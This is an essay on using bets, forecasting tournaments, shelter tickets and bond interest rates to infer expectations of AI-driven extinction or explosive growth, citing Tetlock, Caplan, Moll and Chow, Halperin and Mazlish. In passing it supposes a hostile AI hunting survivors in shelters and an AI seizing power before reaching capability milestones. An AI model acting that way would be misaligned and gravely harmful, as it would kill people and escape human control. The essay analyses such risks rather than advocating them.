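Suppose a ticket admits one person to a shelter during 2035, and a typical buyer would pay $500,000 for the place once disaster was certain. If the buyer sees a 1% chance of a disaster in which the shelter would help, the ticket is worth about $5,000, ignoring any discount for the wait. Someone who sees only the price can't infer the 1%, because a 2% chance of needing a place worth $250,000 would give the same price. Wealthy buyers would pay more for the same protection, so a rise in their number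 could be mistaken for a rise in danger.

Comparing the prices of different tickets can be more informative. If tickets for 2030 cost $2,000 and tickets for 2035 cost $6,000, traders probably think 2035 is about three times as dangerous, provided the shelter will be equally good in both years. A refuge could also issue some tickets that are valid only if a government adopts a particular policy and others that are valid only if it doesn't. The difference in price would suggest whether traders thought the policy would make a catastrophe more likely, though it might also reflect anything else they expected to accompany the policy.

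Ticket prices don't measure the risk of extinction, because nobody will use a shelter that can't save its occupants. Suppose traders see a 2% chance of a disaster that people in shelters would survive and a 1% chance of one that would kill everybody. If a place in a shelter would be worth $500,000 in a survivable disaster, a ticket is worth $10,000. Traders then learn that half of the disasters they thought survivable would kill people in shelters too. The chance of extinction has doubled to 2%, but the ticket price has fallen to $5,000, so anyone using the price as a warning would wrongly conclude that the world had become safer.

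This is a serious flaw for bets on hostile AI, which, unlike radiation, might search for survivors. The scheme suits war and disease better. It also needs actual shelters, whose owners would have to honour the tickets when courts had stopped working and the guards might prefer to admit their own families. If nobody trusted a refuge to do so, a low ticket price would reflect that distrust more than the probability of extinction.

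### Paying forecasters to predict one another

The remaining approach is to bet on what other people will say about extinction, which can be settled as soon as next month. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by having them state a measurable event and a deadline, then waiting for the result, but Harford notes that for the death of all humans, waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". In Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, for example, traders bet on whether the median expert in the next large survey of AI researchers will give such outcomes more than a 5% chance. They put the probability of that at 69%. Whichever side wins can collect when the survey appears, but winning only requires predicting what AI researchers will say, and the researchers may be wrong about the risk.

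Reciprocal scoring is a way to elicit careful forecasts. In a simple version, two groups separately answer the same question about extinction risk. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer and earns more the closer the prediction is. The organisers can pay everyone as soon as both groups have finished. If members of the other group are trying to work out the truth from roughly the same evidence, a forecaster can best predict their answer by trying to work out the truth too.

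Suppose the penalty is the square of the error, measured in percentage points. If the other group's median is 2%, the penalty is zero for an answer of 2%, 64 points for 10% and 784 points for 30%. A forecaster who thinks the median is equally likely to be 2% or 10% should answer 6%, for a penalty of 16 points either way. This rule gives forecasters little reason to distinguish between small probabilities. Answers of 0.01% and 1% differ by a factor of 100, but the penalty for confusing them is less than one point. For rare disasters, scoring the ratio between the forecaster's answer and the median would make more sense.

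Karger and Tetlock tested reciprocal scoring in 2021 with Joshua Monrad and Barbara Mellers. They first used questions whose answers could be checked, and people rewarded for predicting other forecasters did about as well as people rewarded for predicting the actual outcomes. They then applied the method to the effects of policies against Covid-19, where nobody can observe how many people would have died under the policies that governments did not choose. The first test is better evidence of accuracy, because the forecasts in the second could not be checked. But the first test used ordinary questions that forecasters could answer from experience, and nobody has comparable experience of human extinction.

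Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues described a tournament that used the method for its long-range questions. The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median specialist put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were about 0.4% for superforecasters and 3% for AI specialists. Participants also predicted both groups' estimates. In both groups, those whose predictions were more accurate tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic risk.

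That pattern may favour the optimists, since people who are good at predicting other forecasters are often good at predicting events. But it could also arise because people commonly assume that others think as they do. Under that assumption, a participant with a low estimate will predict superforecasters whose estimates are also low well without any special skill, while someone who puts the risk at 40% will predict them badly, whether or not 40% is right.

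Suppose, as an extreme case of conformity, that ten forecasters each privately put the risk at 30% but believe the others would say 2%. Each earns the most by answering 2%, so the median will be 2% and their mistaken belief about one another will appear correct. The same can happen with any number that the participants expect one another to give, so a well-known earlier estimate could determine the result before anyone has thought about the question. Keeping the groups apart prevents open collusion, but they may still have read the same earlier estimate.

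Organisers can ask forecasters for their private beliefs as well as their predictions of the other group, but the scoring then gives forecasters no direct reason to be careful about those beliefs. Reciprocal scoring alone would have rewarded a person with unusual evidence for hiding it. The tournament also rewarded good explanations, which gave that person a reason to share the evidence and persuade the group, though the two groups barely changed each other's views.

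Another Manifold market is designed to avoid conformity by waiting for wiser judges. In 2100, its creator or a successor will poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences on what probability people should have given in 2023 to a catastrophe from AI before 2075, including fates worse than extinction. Someone who thought the risk was 40% can win even if humanity survives, because the judges might agree that it was lucky. But the judges will know that humanity survived, and people who know an outcome tend to think it was likely all along. Traders must also wait more than 70 years for their mana.

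## Bets on events that would come before catastrophe

Bettors who don't want to wait until 2100 can make a proxy bet, which is a bet on an observable event that they expect much sooner, before or instead of catastrophe. The bet settles while money still has value, and neither side has to pay in advance. For example, someone who thinks AI will transform the economy before it kills anyone could bet on rapid economic growth.

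### The growth bet of August 2026

In August 2026, five people agreed on X to such a bet, which the economist Benjamin Moll had proposed. The terms are on Moll's site under the title *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person (output per person, adjusted for inflation) rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. It normally rises by about 2% a year.

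| Bets on fast growth | Owes if wrong | Bets against it | Owes if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The odds are 4 to 1, so each side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. The sums rise with consumer prices. Nobody has put money in escrow, so Ho's promise to pay up to $200,000 is backed by his reputation. If the philosopher MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity. Any other winner will receive cash.

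The bettors compare output per person in each quarter with the highest level it had reached at least a year earlier, so that a recovery doesn't count as explosive growth. Suppose output per person falls by 12% in a recession and a year later is 2% above its old peak. It has risen by 16% in a year, but the country is barely richer than before the recession.

They also agreed to count only humans in the population. Otherwise, if AI doubled output and official statisticians counted one AI system for every human, output per head would appear unchanged, and the fast-growth side would lose even though its prediction was right.

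The fast-growth side gets paid as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter. The other side must wait for the first estimate of the last quarter of 2033, due in early 2034. The early payout is the most valuable clause for anyone who fears that explosive growth will lead to catastrophe, because a winner in 2030 who had to wait until 2034 might not live to collect. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the government's third estimate, but later revisions won't reopen the bet.

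The bet's winning condition doesn't mention AI, though its title does. American output per person grew by more than 15% in 1942, as the country mobilised for war, and another mobilisation on that scale could win the bet for the fast-growth side. But that side would lose if growth held steady at 14% a year for seven years, even though Americans would become two and a half times as rich.

Tabarrok, who had called a bet a tax on bullshit, thought both sides were sincere. He sided with Moll in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Published forecasts differ at least as widely as the bettors do. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%. Several economists quoted in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic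 Effects of AI* doubted that a developed economy could sustain even double-digit growth, because none has done so before.

### Correcting the odds for abundance

The 20% break-even figure assumes that a dollar is as useful after explosive growth as without it. Suppose it would do the winner only a quarter as much good. Someone who puts fast growth at 20% and risks $1 has an 80% chance of losing it. To break even, they need a prize *W* for which

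0.20 × 0.25 × *W* = 0.80 × 1

The prize must be $16, so the fast-growth side needs odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

| Value of a dollar after fast growth, compared with no fast growth | Odds needed at a 20% belief | Belief needed to accept 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 87% | 4.6 to 1 | 22% |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 33% |
| A quarter | 16 to 1 | 50% |
| A tenth | 40 to 1 | 71% |

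If both sides agree on the quarter, people betting against fast growth at 4 to 1 expect to gain as long as they think its probability is below 50%. Ho could therefore have found the odds attractive even if he thought his side was only somewhat more likely to win than lose. At 16 to 1, the threshold returns to 20%.

The correction for the 2026 bet is probably much smaller, because the bet settles immediately and the winners may collect when the boom has only begun. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income, a person who has become 15% richer values a dollar 87% as much as before. The winners would need the larger correction if they expected to save the money until everyone was several times richer, or if they already felt rich because they could see the boom coming. Someone who had lost their job to AI might value a dollar more than before.

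Matthew Barnett, the forecaster who bet Caplan that AI would pass his exams, has another bet with him that deals with abundance by tying the payment to the stock market. Under the terms in Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if, by 1 January 2043, the world's real output in some year exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. Caplan would then owe him the current value of $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 stock index on 27 July 2023. Otherwise, Barnett would owe Caplan the current value of $500 invested on the same day. The world economy has been growing by about 3% a year, so it has not come close to meeting Barnett's condition.

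Caplan chose shares because $2,000 in cash would be trivial if Barnett was right. Suppose shares double by 2043 with ordinary growth but rise eightfold with explosive growth. Barnett would then risk $1,000 to win $16,000, or 16 to 1. In general, the shares must be worth four times as much with explosive growth as without it to offset each dollar being worth a quarter as much.

A share index might not rise even if transformative AI produces large economic gains. The gains could go to companies outside the index, to workers or to governments, and higher interest rates could lower share prices even as profits rose. The loser could also owe much more than expected, though anyone worried about that can buy the shares at the start.

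Stakes set as a fraction of income would track each bettor's finances more closely. Suppose the no-growth side promised 4% of a year's income against 1% from the fast-growth side. If everyone's income quadrupled, the 4% would be four times as many dollars and would matter to the winner about as much as 4% does now, so the bet would need no further correction. But if AI enriched investors and put economists out of work, 4% of an economist's income might be very little. Incomes are also private, and a loser could defer income until after the bet had settled.

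Caplan has also made a bet that covers both disaster and abundance. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he promises to pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, $5,000 if, by the end of 2044, annual world output has risen to at least four times its 2024 level or fallen to half of it or less. Otherwise Karnofsky owes him $1,000. Caplan is the judge, and he will try to count even factories that AI systems build in space for their own purposes.

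Combining the two outcomes partly solves the problem of abundance. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to world output, it falls to a quarter in the feast and doubles in the famine. Someone who gives each outcome a 10% chance expects a benefit worth $1,125 in today's money against an expected loss of $800. If they gave the feast a 20% chance and the famine none, the expected benefit would be only $250. But the bet still can't reward a prediction of extinction, and its financial stakes are void if either man dies before it is settled.

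### The milestones of 2022

Growth is a late sign of what AI can do, and Barnett had earlier bet on technical achievements that should come sooner. In April 2022, a LessWrong post put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. In response, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022) listed seven achievements in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by a set deadline. They offered even odds for 1 January 2026. For 1 January 2030, anyone who expected faster progress had to risk $3 to win $1.

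As of December 2026, AI has clearly met two of the seven conditions, enough to beat both versions of the offer.

| Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Not established, and faulty answers in the exam may make it unreachable |
| A training run of more than 10^30 calculations, or one that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices | Cost condition plausibly met, but without a public estimate that settles it |
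| Above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Met in 2024 |
| Above 80% on the hardest programming problems in a test called APPS, at the first attempt | Probably within reach of current models, but without a clear published result |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at nearly human speed | Not established |
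| A Tesla that drives itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not established |

The exam condition shows how a technicality can stop a proxy from measuring the intended ability. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 100 virology questions and found errors in 57, including 33 with the wrong answer marked as correct. An AI that answered every question truthfully would therefore score well below 80%. The best models of 2024 scored about 60% on the original questions, but around 90% on those without errors. On a harder successor to the whole exam, the top score in September 2026 was 92%, according to Vals AI's *MMLU Pro*.

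The training condition depends on information that companies keep private. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations, or one two-thousandth of the threshold. It estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Renting those hours from a cloud provider would cost $1 billion only if the price were at least about $4.07 an hour, and the required price is higher still because the bet sets the $1 billion in 2022 dollars.

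Newer runs may well have passed the threshold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing went to final training runs, so a company's total spending is weak evidence about any single run.

Two people took the offer. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on the 2030 one. A reader asked Helm-Burger why he hadn't demanded payment in advance, as in Yudkowsky's bet. He answered that he was betting only on frightening progress by the deadline. He also said he cared more about showing he took his beliefs seriously than about the money.

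Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, before AI had clearly met any of the conditions. Barnett admitted that he hadn't looked closely at the tests before betting. When he later downloaded the MATH problems, he judged that about 80% needed no real mathematical insight.

Losing the bet led him to bring forward his median date for AI that does very well in college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and for AI that radically changes human life from about 2070 to 2047. He still saw a huge gap between passing tests and reshaping the economy. The bet therefore provided some evidence about transformative AI, but much weaker evidence than about AI's performance on exams.

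The offer also did little to test the belief that prompted it. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should have accepted only if they also saw a more than 50% chance of two of these milestones being met by 2026, or more than 75% by 2030. Barnett thought such a person should give the milestones those chances, since they fell well short of human-level AI. One critic replied that he agreed with much of the original post but still wouldn't take the bet, because the jump from 30% to 70% was too big.

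### Settling before the event

Barnett and Besiroglu offered to split their long-term bet into two-year contracts. In an earlier version of the method, which Besiroglu described in *Tamay's Shortform* (Tamay, 2022), both bettors report their current odds after an agreed period, and either may then end the bet. The payment depends on how far the average of their reported odds has moved from the original odds.

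Suppose two people bet $1,000 in total at an implied probability of 50%, and two years later they report probabilities of 50% and 70%. The average has risen by ten points, so the person who bet on the event might receive $100. To discourage lying, each must accept further bets on either side at the odds they report. A commenter noted that one bettor could still owe the other money when neither had changed their mind, because the original odds may have been closer to one bettor's belief than to the other's.

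The method doesn't work for extinction itself, even though changes in opinion can be settled while everyone is alive, because the safeguard would fail. A pessimist who honestly reported a 30% chance of extinction would have to take the extinction side of a new bet at those odds and could never collect on it, so they would do better to report a number near zero. The method can shorten the wait for a proxy bet to settle, but the bet still has to be on a proxy.

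### When the warning never comes

A bet on a proxy event pays a pessimist only if the event happens before the catastrophe. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that AI could probably be dangerous well before it could push world growth above 30%. The 2022 milestones have a similar problem, since AI might become dangerous before reaching them. One reader pointed out that an AI might seize power without being able to wash dishes, and the original poster thought that an AI could become superb at writing software while cars still couldn't drive themselves.

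A bet on rapid economic growth can be unattractive even to someone very worried about extinction, because extinction may come without such growth first. Suppose a person puts the chance of extinction by the end of 2033 at 20%, but expects only a quarter of those catastrophes to follow a year of 15% growth. They also see a 5% chance of such growth without extinction. Their total probability of a year of 15% growth is then 10%, half their probability of extinction.

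| Outcome by the end of 2033 | Chance | Result of risking $1 at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, with or without a later extinction | 10% | Wins $4 |
| Extinction without fast growth | 15% | Nobody collects |
| Survival without fast growth | 75% | Loses $1 |

This person expects to lose 35 cents for each dollar at risk, even before correcting for abundance, so an observer couldn't tell from a refusal whether their fear was sincere. An observer couldn't infer fear from acceptance either, because someone who expects AI to bring only prosperity has an even better reason to bet on growth.

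A proxy that sounds more like a catastrophe isn't necessarily better. One suggestion was to bet on whether AI will cause more than 0.001 deaths per 100,000 people by 2050. In a world of eight billion people, that is about 80 deaths, which self-driving car accidents could easily cause.

Precautions can also make the event a poorer test of a pessimist's forecast. If governments or companies slowed AI down because they took the danger seriously, a person who had bet on rapid progress would lose. A reader willing to take the 2030 version of Barnett's offer wanted to cancel the bet if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. Another asked whether OpenAI's months of testing before it released GPT-4 would count as slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer.

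### Betting on protective policies

In 2026, Simon Lermen proposed that pessimists bet on precautions being taken. They would then win money in the futures where they expect to live longest. He suggested questions such as whether the United States will pass a moratorium on new data centres by 2030 or sign a meaningful agreement on advanced AI with China.

Suppose a market's odds imply a 10% chance of a moratorium, and the pessimist agrees with that estimate. The pessimist bets $100 at 9 to 1 that it will pass, and stands to win $900. The pessimist thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if the moratorium passes and a 50% chance if it doesn't.

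| Outcome | Chance | Pessimist's result | Use for savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium passes, humanity survives | 9% | Wins $900 | Lasting |
| Moratorium passes, humanity dies out | 1% | Wins $900 | Only until extinction |
| No moratorium, humanity survives | 45% | Loses $100 | Lasting |
| No moratorium, humanity dies out | 45% | Loses $100 | Only until extinction |

The pessimist would break even if a dollar mattered equally in all four rows, but savings for old age matter only in the two futures with survivors. Counting only those two, the pessimist expects to gain $81 and lose $45. They could pay almost 17 cents for a share that pays $1 if the moratorium passes, even though they think it has only a 10% chance of passing.

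As with Caplan's choice between a bet and a bond, the advantage depends on what the pessimist would otherwise do with the money. It disappears if they would have spent the $100 on a holiday next year.

Lermen saw the pessimist's natural opponent as an accelerationist who expects rapid AI development to make galaxies available to buy. The accelerationist has most use for money if no moratorium passes, so both could gain from the bet even if they agreed on the chances of a moratorium. Someone who thinks advanced AI is far away has no special reason to take either side, but the pessimist can bet with anyone who has a view about the vote.

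Lermen was thinking mainly of what people could buy for themselves. It's harder to say which side pessimists should take if they want to spend their winnings on reducing the danger. If a strong policy solves the problem, more money may achieve little, and if no policy comes close to passing, it may be too late to help. Money might do the most good when a weak policy passes or a strong one narrowly fails. A campaigner may therefore prefer to bet against the moratorium, so that the bet pays for further work if the moratorium fails.

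The terms are weak evidence about the chance of extinction. A person who buys at 15 cents may think the moratorium is likely to pass, or may just want to have money if it does, because the world would then be safer. If many pessimists bought for the second reason, the price would also become a worse forecast of whether the moratorium will pass.

People can influence a vote, whereas Moll and MacAskill can do almost nothing to change American growth. In the example, the pessimist is $1,000 better off if the moratorium passes than if it fails, and the other trader is $1,000 better off if it fails. The pessimist already wanted the policy, so the bet may add little to their effort, but it could give a previously indifferent trader a reason to lobby against the moratorium. That hardly matters at $1,000, but a large market could attract legislators or their staff, who could trade on private knowledge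 or change the result. The pessimist also can't give their $100 to the campaign while it is locked up on the exchange.

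## What interest rates should reveal about expectations of AI

Markets on moratoriums or extinction have to attract traders before their prices are informative, but the bond market already has traders. A person who buys a ten-year government bond pays now for a larger sum in ten years, which is worth having only if people are still alive to spend it. An ordinary bond is therefore already a survival contract, and investors who came to fear extinction should pay less for it. When a bond's price falls, its interest rate rises, because the buyer gets the same repayment for less money. Hanson hinted at this in 2007, when he told Yudkowsky that the gold contracts in "The Apocalypse Bet" would merely reproduce interest rates.

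Chow, Halperin and Mazlish developed the idea in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. People who expect to be dead next year have no reason to save, and people who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to, because an extra dollar is more useful to them now, while they are poorer. Either expectation makes people lend less and try to borrow more, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract lenders. Yet the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI, good or bad, was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly underestimating it.

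### From one saver to the interest rate

Suppose a saver is deciding whether to spend $1 now or lend it for a year at a real rate *r*. Lending makes sense only if the repayment of 1 + *r* dollars will do at least as much good as the dollar would do today. The answer depends on four numbers:

- *d* is impatience, the annual rate at which the saver discounts the future even if nothing else changes.
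- *x* is the annual extinction risk, the probability that humanity ends in a given year if it has survived until then.
- *g* is the growth in the saver's spending over the year.
- *γ* measures how fast the value of extra spending falls. If *γ* is 1, a person whose spending rises by 1% values another dollar about 1% less. If *γ* is 2, they value it about 2% less.

The saver breaks even when

(1 + *r*) × (1 − *x*) = (1 + *d*) × (1 + *g*)^*γ*

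If the market rate is below this level, savers like this one stop lending and start borrowing, and the shortage of loans pushes the rate up. If the rate is above this level, they lend more, which pushes it down. For small percentages, the break-even rate is roughly *d* + *x* + *γg*. Economists call the version without extinction the Ramsey rule.

Uncertainty lowers the rate. A saver who might be poorer next year would find a dollar especially useful then, and so will lend for less. If growth follows a bell curve with variance *v*, the rule becomes

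*r* ≈ *d* + *x* + *γg* − ½*γ*(*γ* + 1)*v*

The last term is negligible when growth typically differs from its average by two percentage points. When growth typically differs by ten points, the term lowers the rate by about one point if *γ* is 1 and six points if *γ* is 3. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) derive a closely related formula in which uncertainty about the long-run growth rate matters more the longer a bond has until maturity.

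The table applies the rule with impatience of 1% a year and no uncertainty.

| What savers expect | Annual extinction risk | Annual growth | Real rate if *γ* is 1 | Real rate if *γ* is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal growth | none | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Normal growth with a risk of extinction | 2% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Growth twice as fast | none | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Explosive growth | none | 30% | 31% | 61% |

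Chow and colleagues used the 3% and 31% figures to illustrate their case, and noted that real rates in their data had never gone above 5%. But an observer can conclude little from one rate, because a rate of 5% in the table could mean a 2% annual risk of extinction, a doubling of growth, or an ordinary economy whose savers value extra spending in the way assumed in the last column.

### Why disaster and abundance look alike

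The explosive case in the table assumes that everyone is certain it will happen. Suppose instead that investors see a 50% chance that growth will jump to 30% tomorrow and stay there for 30 years, and a 50% chance that it will remain at the usual 2%. With *γ* at 1, the correct 30-year rate is 5.4%. The shorthand rule with no allowance for uncertainty would give 17%, because it uses average expected growth, which is 16%.

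The bond's price explains the difference. With normal growth, a promise of $1 in 30 years is worth about 41 cents today. After 30 years of explosive growth, people would be more than 2,000 times as rich, and an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to them. Nearly all the bond's value comes from the half of futures with normal growth, so its price falls by half, to about 20 cents. Over 30 years, that adds only 2.4 percentage points to the annual interest rate.

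A 50% chance of extinction within the 30 years would also halve the price and give a rate of 5.4%. Andrews and Farboodi state more generally that if money stops mattering after some date, bond prices depend on when people expect that date to come, not on whether they will then be dead or have everything they want.

The same arithmetic limits what we can rule out from a long-term rate. A 10% chance that money becomes worthless within 30 years raises the 30-year rate from 3% to about 3.4%, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary fluctuation. A 50% chance within ten years would raise the ten-year rate to more than 10%, which would be obvious. Low rates are therefore good evidence that most investors were not confident that transformative AI was imminent, but they do little to show that investors dismissed the possibility.

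*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) offers a fuller calibration. One version of its model follows the approach of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, but leaves out extinction and assumes that growth rises to 30% once AI arrives. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, took the arrival dates from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and from Metaculus. The 30-year rate would be 7.2% if everyone shared Cotra's expectations and 5.7% with the Metaculus dates. The same economy with no prospect of such AI would have a rate of about 2.8%. The one-year rate hardly changes in either case, at just over 3%, so short-term rates alone would tell an observer almost nothing about these expectations.

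The risk of a disaster that leaves survivors lowers interest rates. Suppose there is a 2% annual chance that everyone's spending will be half what it would otherwise have been, and that the government will still repay its bonds. With *γ* at 1, a dollar would then do twice as much good, so savers want bonds as protection and the real rate falls from 3% to 1%. A 2% annual risk of extinction would instead raise it to 5%. If people saw a 1% annual risk of each, the two effects would cancel and the rate would be 3%, the same as with neither risk.

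A second price can help separate some of these possibilities. Andrews and Farboodi compare an ordinary government bond with an inflation-linked one that matures on the same day. If investors think money is more likely to be worthless by then, both prices fall by the same percentage and their ratio stays the same. If the ratio changes, investors must have changed their minds about something else, such as inflation or how rich people will be while money still matters. This test can't distinguish extinction from limitless abundance, because both bonds would be worthless in either case.

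Share prices may not show whether investors expect abundance or extinction. Companies should profit only from abundance, but higher interest rates make their future profits less valuable today. In the simplest model, a share whose dividends grow at the rate *g* forever is worth its next dividend divided by *r* − *g*. With *γ* at 1 and impatience at 1%, the share is worth 100 times its dividend whether growth is 2% or 4%, because the interest rate rises by as much as the growth rate. With *γ* at 2, the same increase in growth lowers the share's price from 33 times the dividend to 20. Extinction risk also lowers the price. A fall in share prices could therefore accompany either expectation, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish preferred to look at real interest rates.

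### The evidence that growth raises rates

Economists had long struggled to confirm even the ordinary part of the rule, that faster growth goes with higher real rates. Most bonds make fixed payments, so researchers had to subtract an unreliable estimate of expected inflation to get the real rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Payments on these bonds rise with prices, so their yields give the real rate directly. In all the available data, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

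Taking that pattern at face value, Chow and colleagues calculated that ten-year rates at the end of 2022 implied average growth of 2.6% a year in the United States and 0.7% in Britain. They admitted that this took a simple fit far too seriously. The data points aren't independent, because growth from 2000 to 2010 and from 2001 to 2011 share nine years, and the countries' economies tend to rise and fall together. A critic on the same forum suggested that interest rates and growth might just have drifted down together over a few decades, in which case the data would amount to little more than two observations. The critic also thought investment opportunities could explain the pattern. When new technology makes factories more profitable, companies borrow more and the economy then grows, even if savers never think about the future.

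Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tried to answer such doubts in later versions of the work. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they added professional forecasts of inflation from 89 countries over 30 years to estimate real rates where no inflation-linked bonds exist. They also compared changes in long-term growth forecasts with changes in rates, and examined how rates moved after bursts of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to saving. A later abstract, reproduced in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), states that higher long-term growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates.

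According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version finds that medium-term real rates are higher in countries and periods with higher growth, and that this holds for both forecast and actual growth. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship, but they mostly used short-term rates or other measures of inflation. The choice of term matters because a central bank that raises short-term rates can slow the economy for a year or two, so high rates can coincide with slow growth. That effect should fade over ten years or more.

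This is decent evidence that investors respond to ordinary differences in growth, such as between 1% and 4%. Investors did not expect 30% growth in any of these countries, so applying the result to transformative AI still relies on theory.

There is much less evidence about extinction. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on how it affects interest rates, so they looked at how people respond to their own risk of death. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In an experiment there, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them they were likely to live longer. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support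 the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future, but they don't show how much a national interest rate would rise, because when one person stops saving, everyone else can still lend.

### The conclusion of 2023

The claim that investors did not expect transformative AI for at least 30 years was based on bond prices at the end of 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT. The post presented it as just one model to weigh against others. Some rates from around that time were hard to take literally. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real rate of −2.4%. With impatience at 1% and *γ* at 1, that rate would mean that savers expected their spending to shrink by 3.4% a year, to less than a fifth of its starting level after 50 years. Hardly anyone believed that, but British pension funds bought such bonds at almost any price because they had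 promised pensions that rise with inflation.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that growth of 30% would outweigh every other influence on interest rates. That is right if investors are nearly sure of such growth and expect it soon. If they see only a modest chance of it some decades away, rates would move by a few tenths of a percentage point, and an ageing population or a change in pension rules could hide that.

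Long-run real rates in the United States have risen by about a percentage point since 2020, but Christensen and Rudebusch's _Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?_ (2026) found that news about AI does not account for the increase. The question was still open in March 2026, when Halperin discussed on the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet visible in interest rates.

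### Can anyone profit from a rate that is too low?

Prices usually contain information because people who know better can make money by correcting them. Chow and colleagues suggested two trades for anyone who thought real interest rates were too low. The simpler one is to take out long-term loans at low rates, an option they had in mind both for individuals and for charities that could spend the money on AI safety. The other is to bet that rates will rise. They estimated that if investors had overlooked transformative AI, traders could make at least $1 trillion in US government bonds alone.

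A trader can bet on rising rates by short selling, which means borrowing a bond, selling it, and buying it back later to return to its owner. Suppose an inflation-linked bond will pay $100 in 30 years and its real rate is 1.6%. The trader sells it for $62. If the rate on such bonds is 4% five years later, the bond costs only $38, and the trader makes about $25 before fees and interest. If the rate hasn't changed, the bond costs $67 because repayment is now closer, and the trader loses $5, less any interest earned on the $62.

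The critic who doubted the historical data argued that this trade is useless to someone who expects transformative AI soon, because it ties up their capital until they are either dead or so rich that money no longer matters to them. An asset guaranteed to pay $100 one day after transformative AI arrives would, like a "yes" share in an extinction market, be worthless to its last holder. It could therefore have a positive price only if each buyer expected to resell it to someone less well informed.

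Like a fully collateralised bet on Polymarket, short selling gives a pessimist no money to spend in the meantime, because the broker holds the proceeds and requires a deposit as well. Suppose a pessimist is certain that AI will kill everyone in ten years. They deposit $20 and will make a $25 profit if other investors take fright within five years. In that case, they get back $45 while it is still useful. Otherwise, the $20 is wasted. The trade is better than spending the $20 now only if they think there is more than a 44% chance that other investors will take fright within five years.

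Pessimists who spend their money instead also affect interest rates, but only slightly. The world saves more than a quarter of what it produces, or roughly $30 trillion a year. A billionaire who spent an extra $100 million a year would reduce that by about one part in 300,000. If ten million well-off people each saved $20,000 less, the reduction would still be under 1%. The critic thought tens of millions of people would have to change their habits before rates moved noticeably. On this view, interest rates reflect what the upper middle class in Europe and the United States expects more than what the best-informed investors know.

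The reply is that bond prices could move years before the event, so a trader could profit if other investors became worried while there was still time to enjoy the money. The critic accepted that this could happen but thought it a different bet, on whether ordinary savers would recognise the danger early enough and save less. That objection is fair for a trader who privately knows the exact date. In practice, news of AI progress reaches everyone over several years, and investors who expected the progress have had plenty of chances to sell to those who noticed it later.

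One commenter pointed out that people who expected transformative AI soon had already made a lot of money from shares in Nvidia and other AI companies. Many of them also thought that property might keep its value after AI transformed the economy. The critic agreed, and said the objection applied only to the original post's narrow case, in which extinction or shared abundance makes savings nearly worthless to everyone. An investor who sees even a 20% chance of a future where wealth still matters has a reason to correct a wrong price, though perhaps by buying shares instead of selling bonds.

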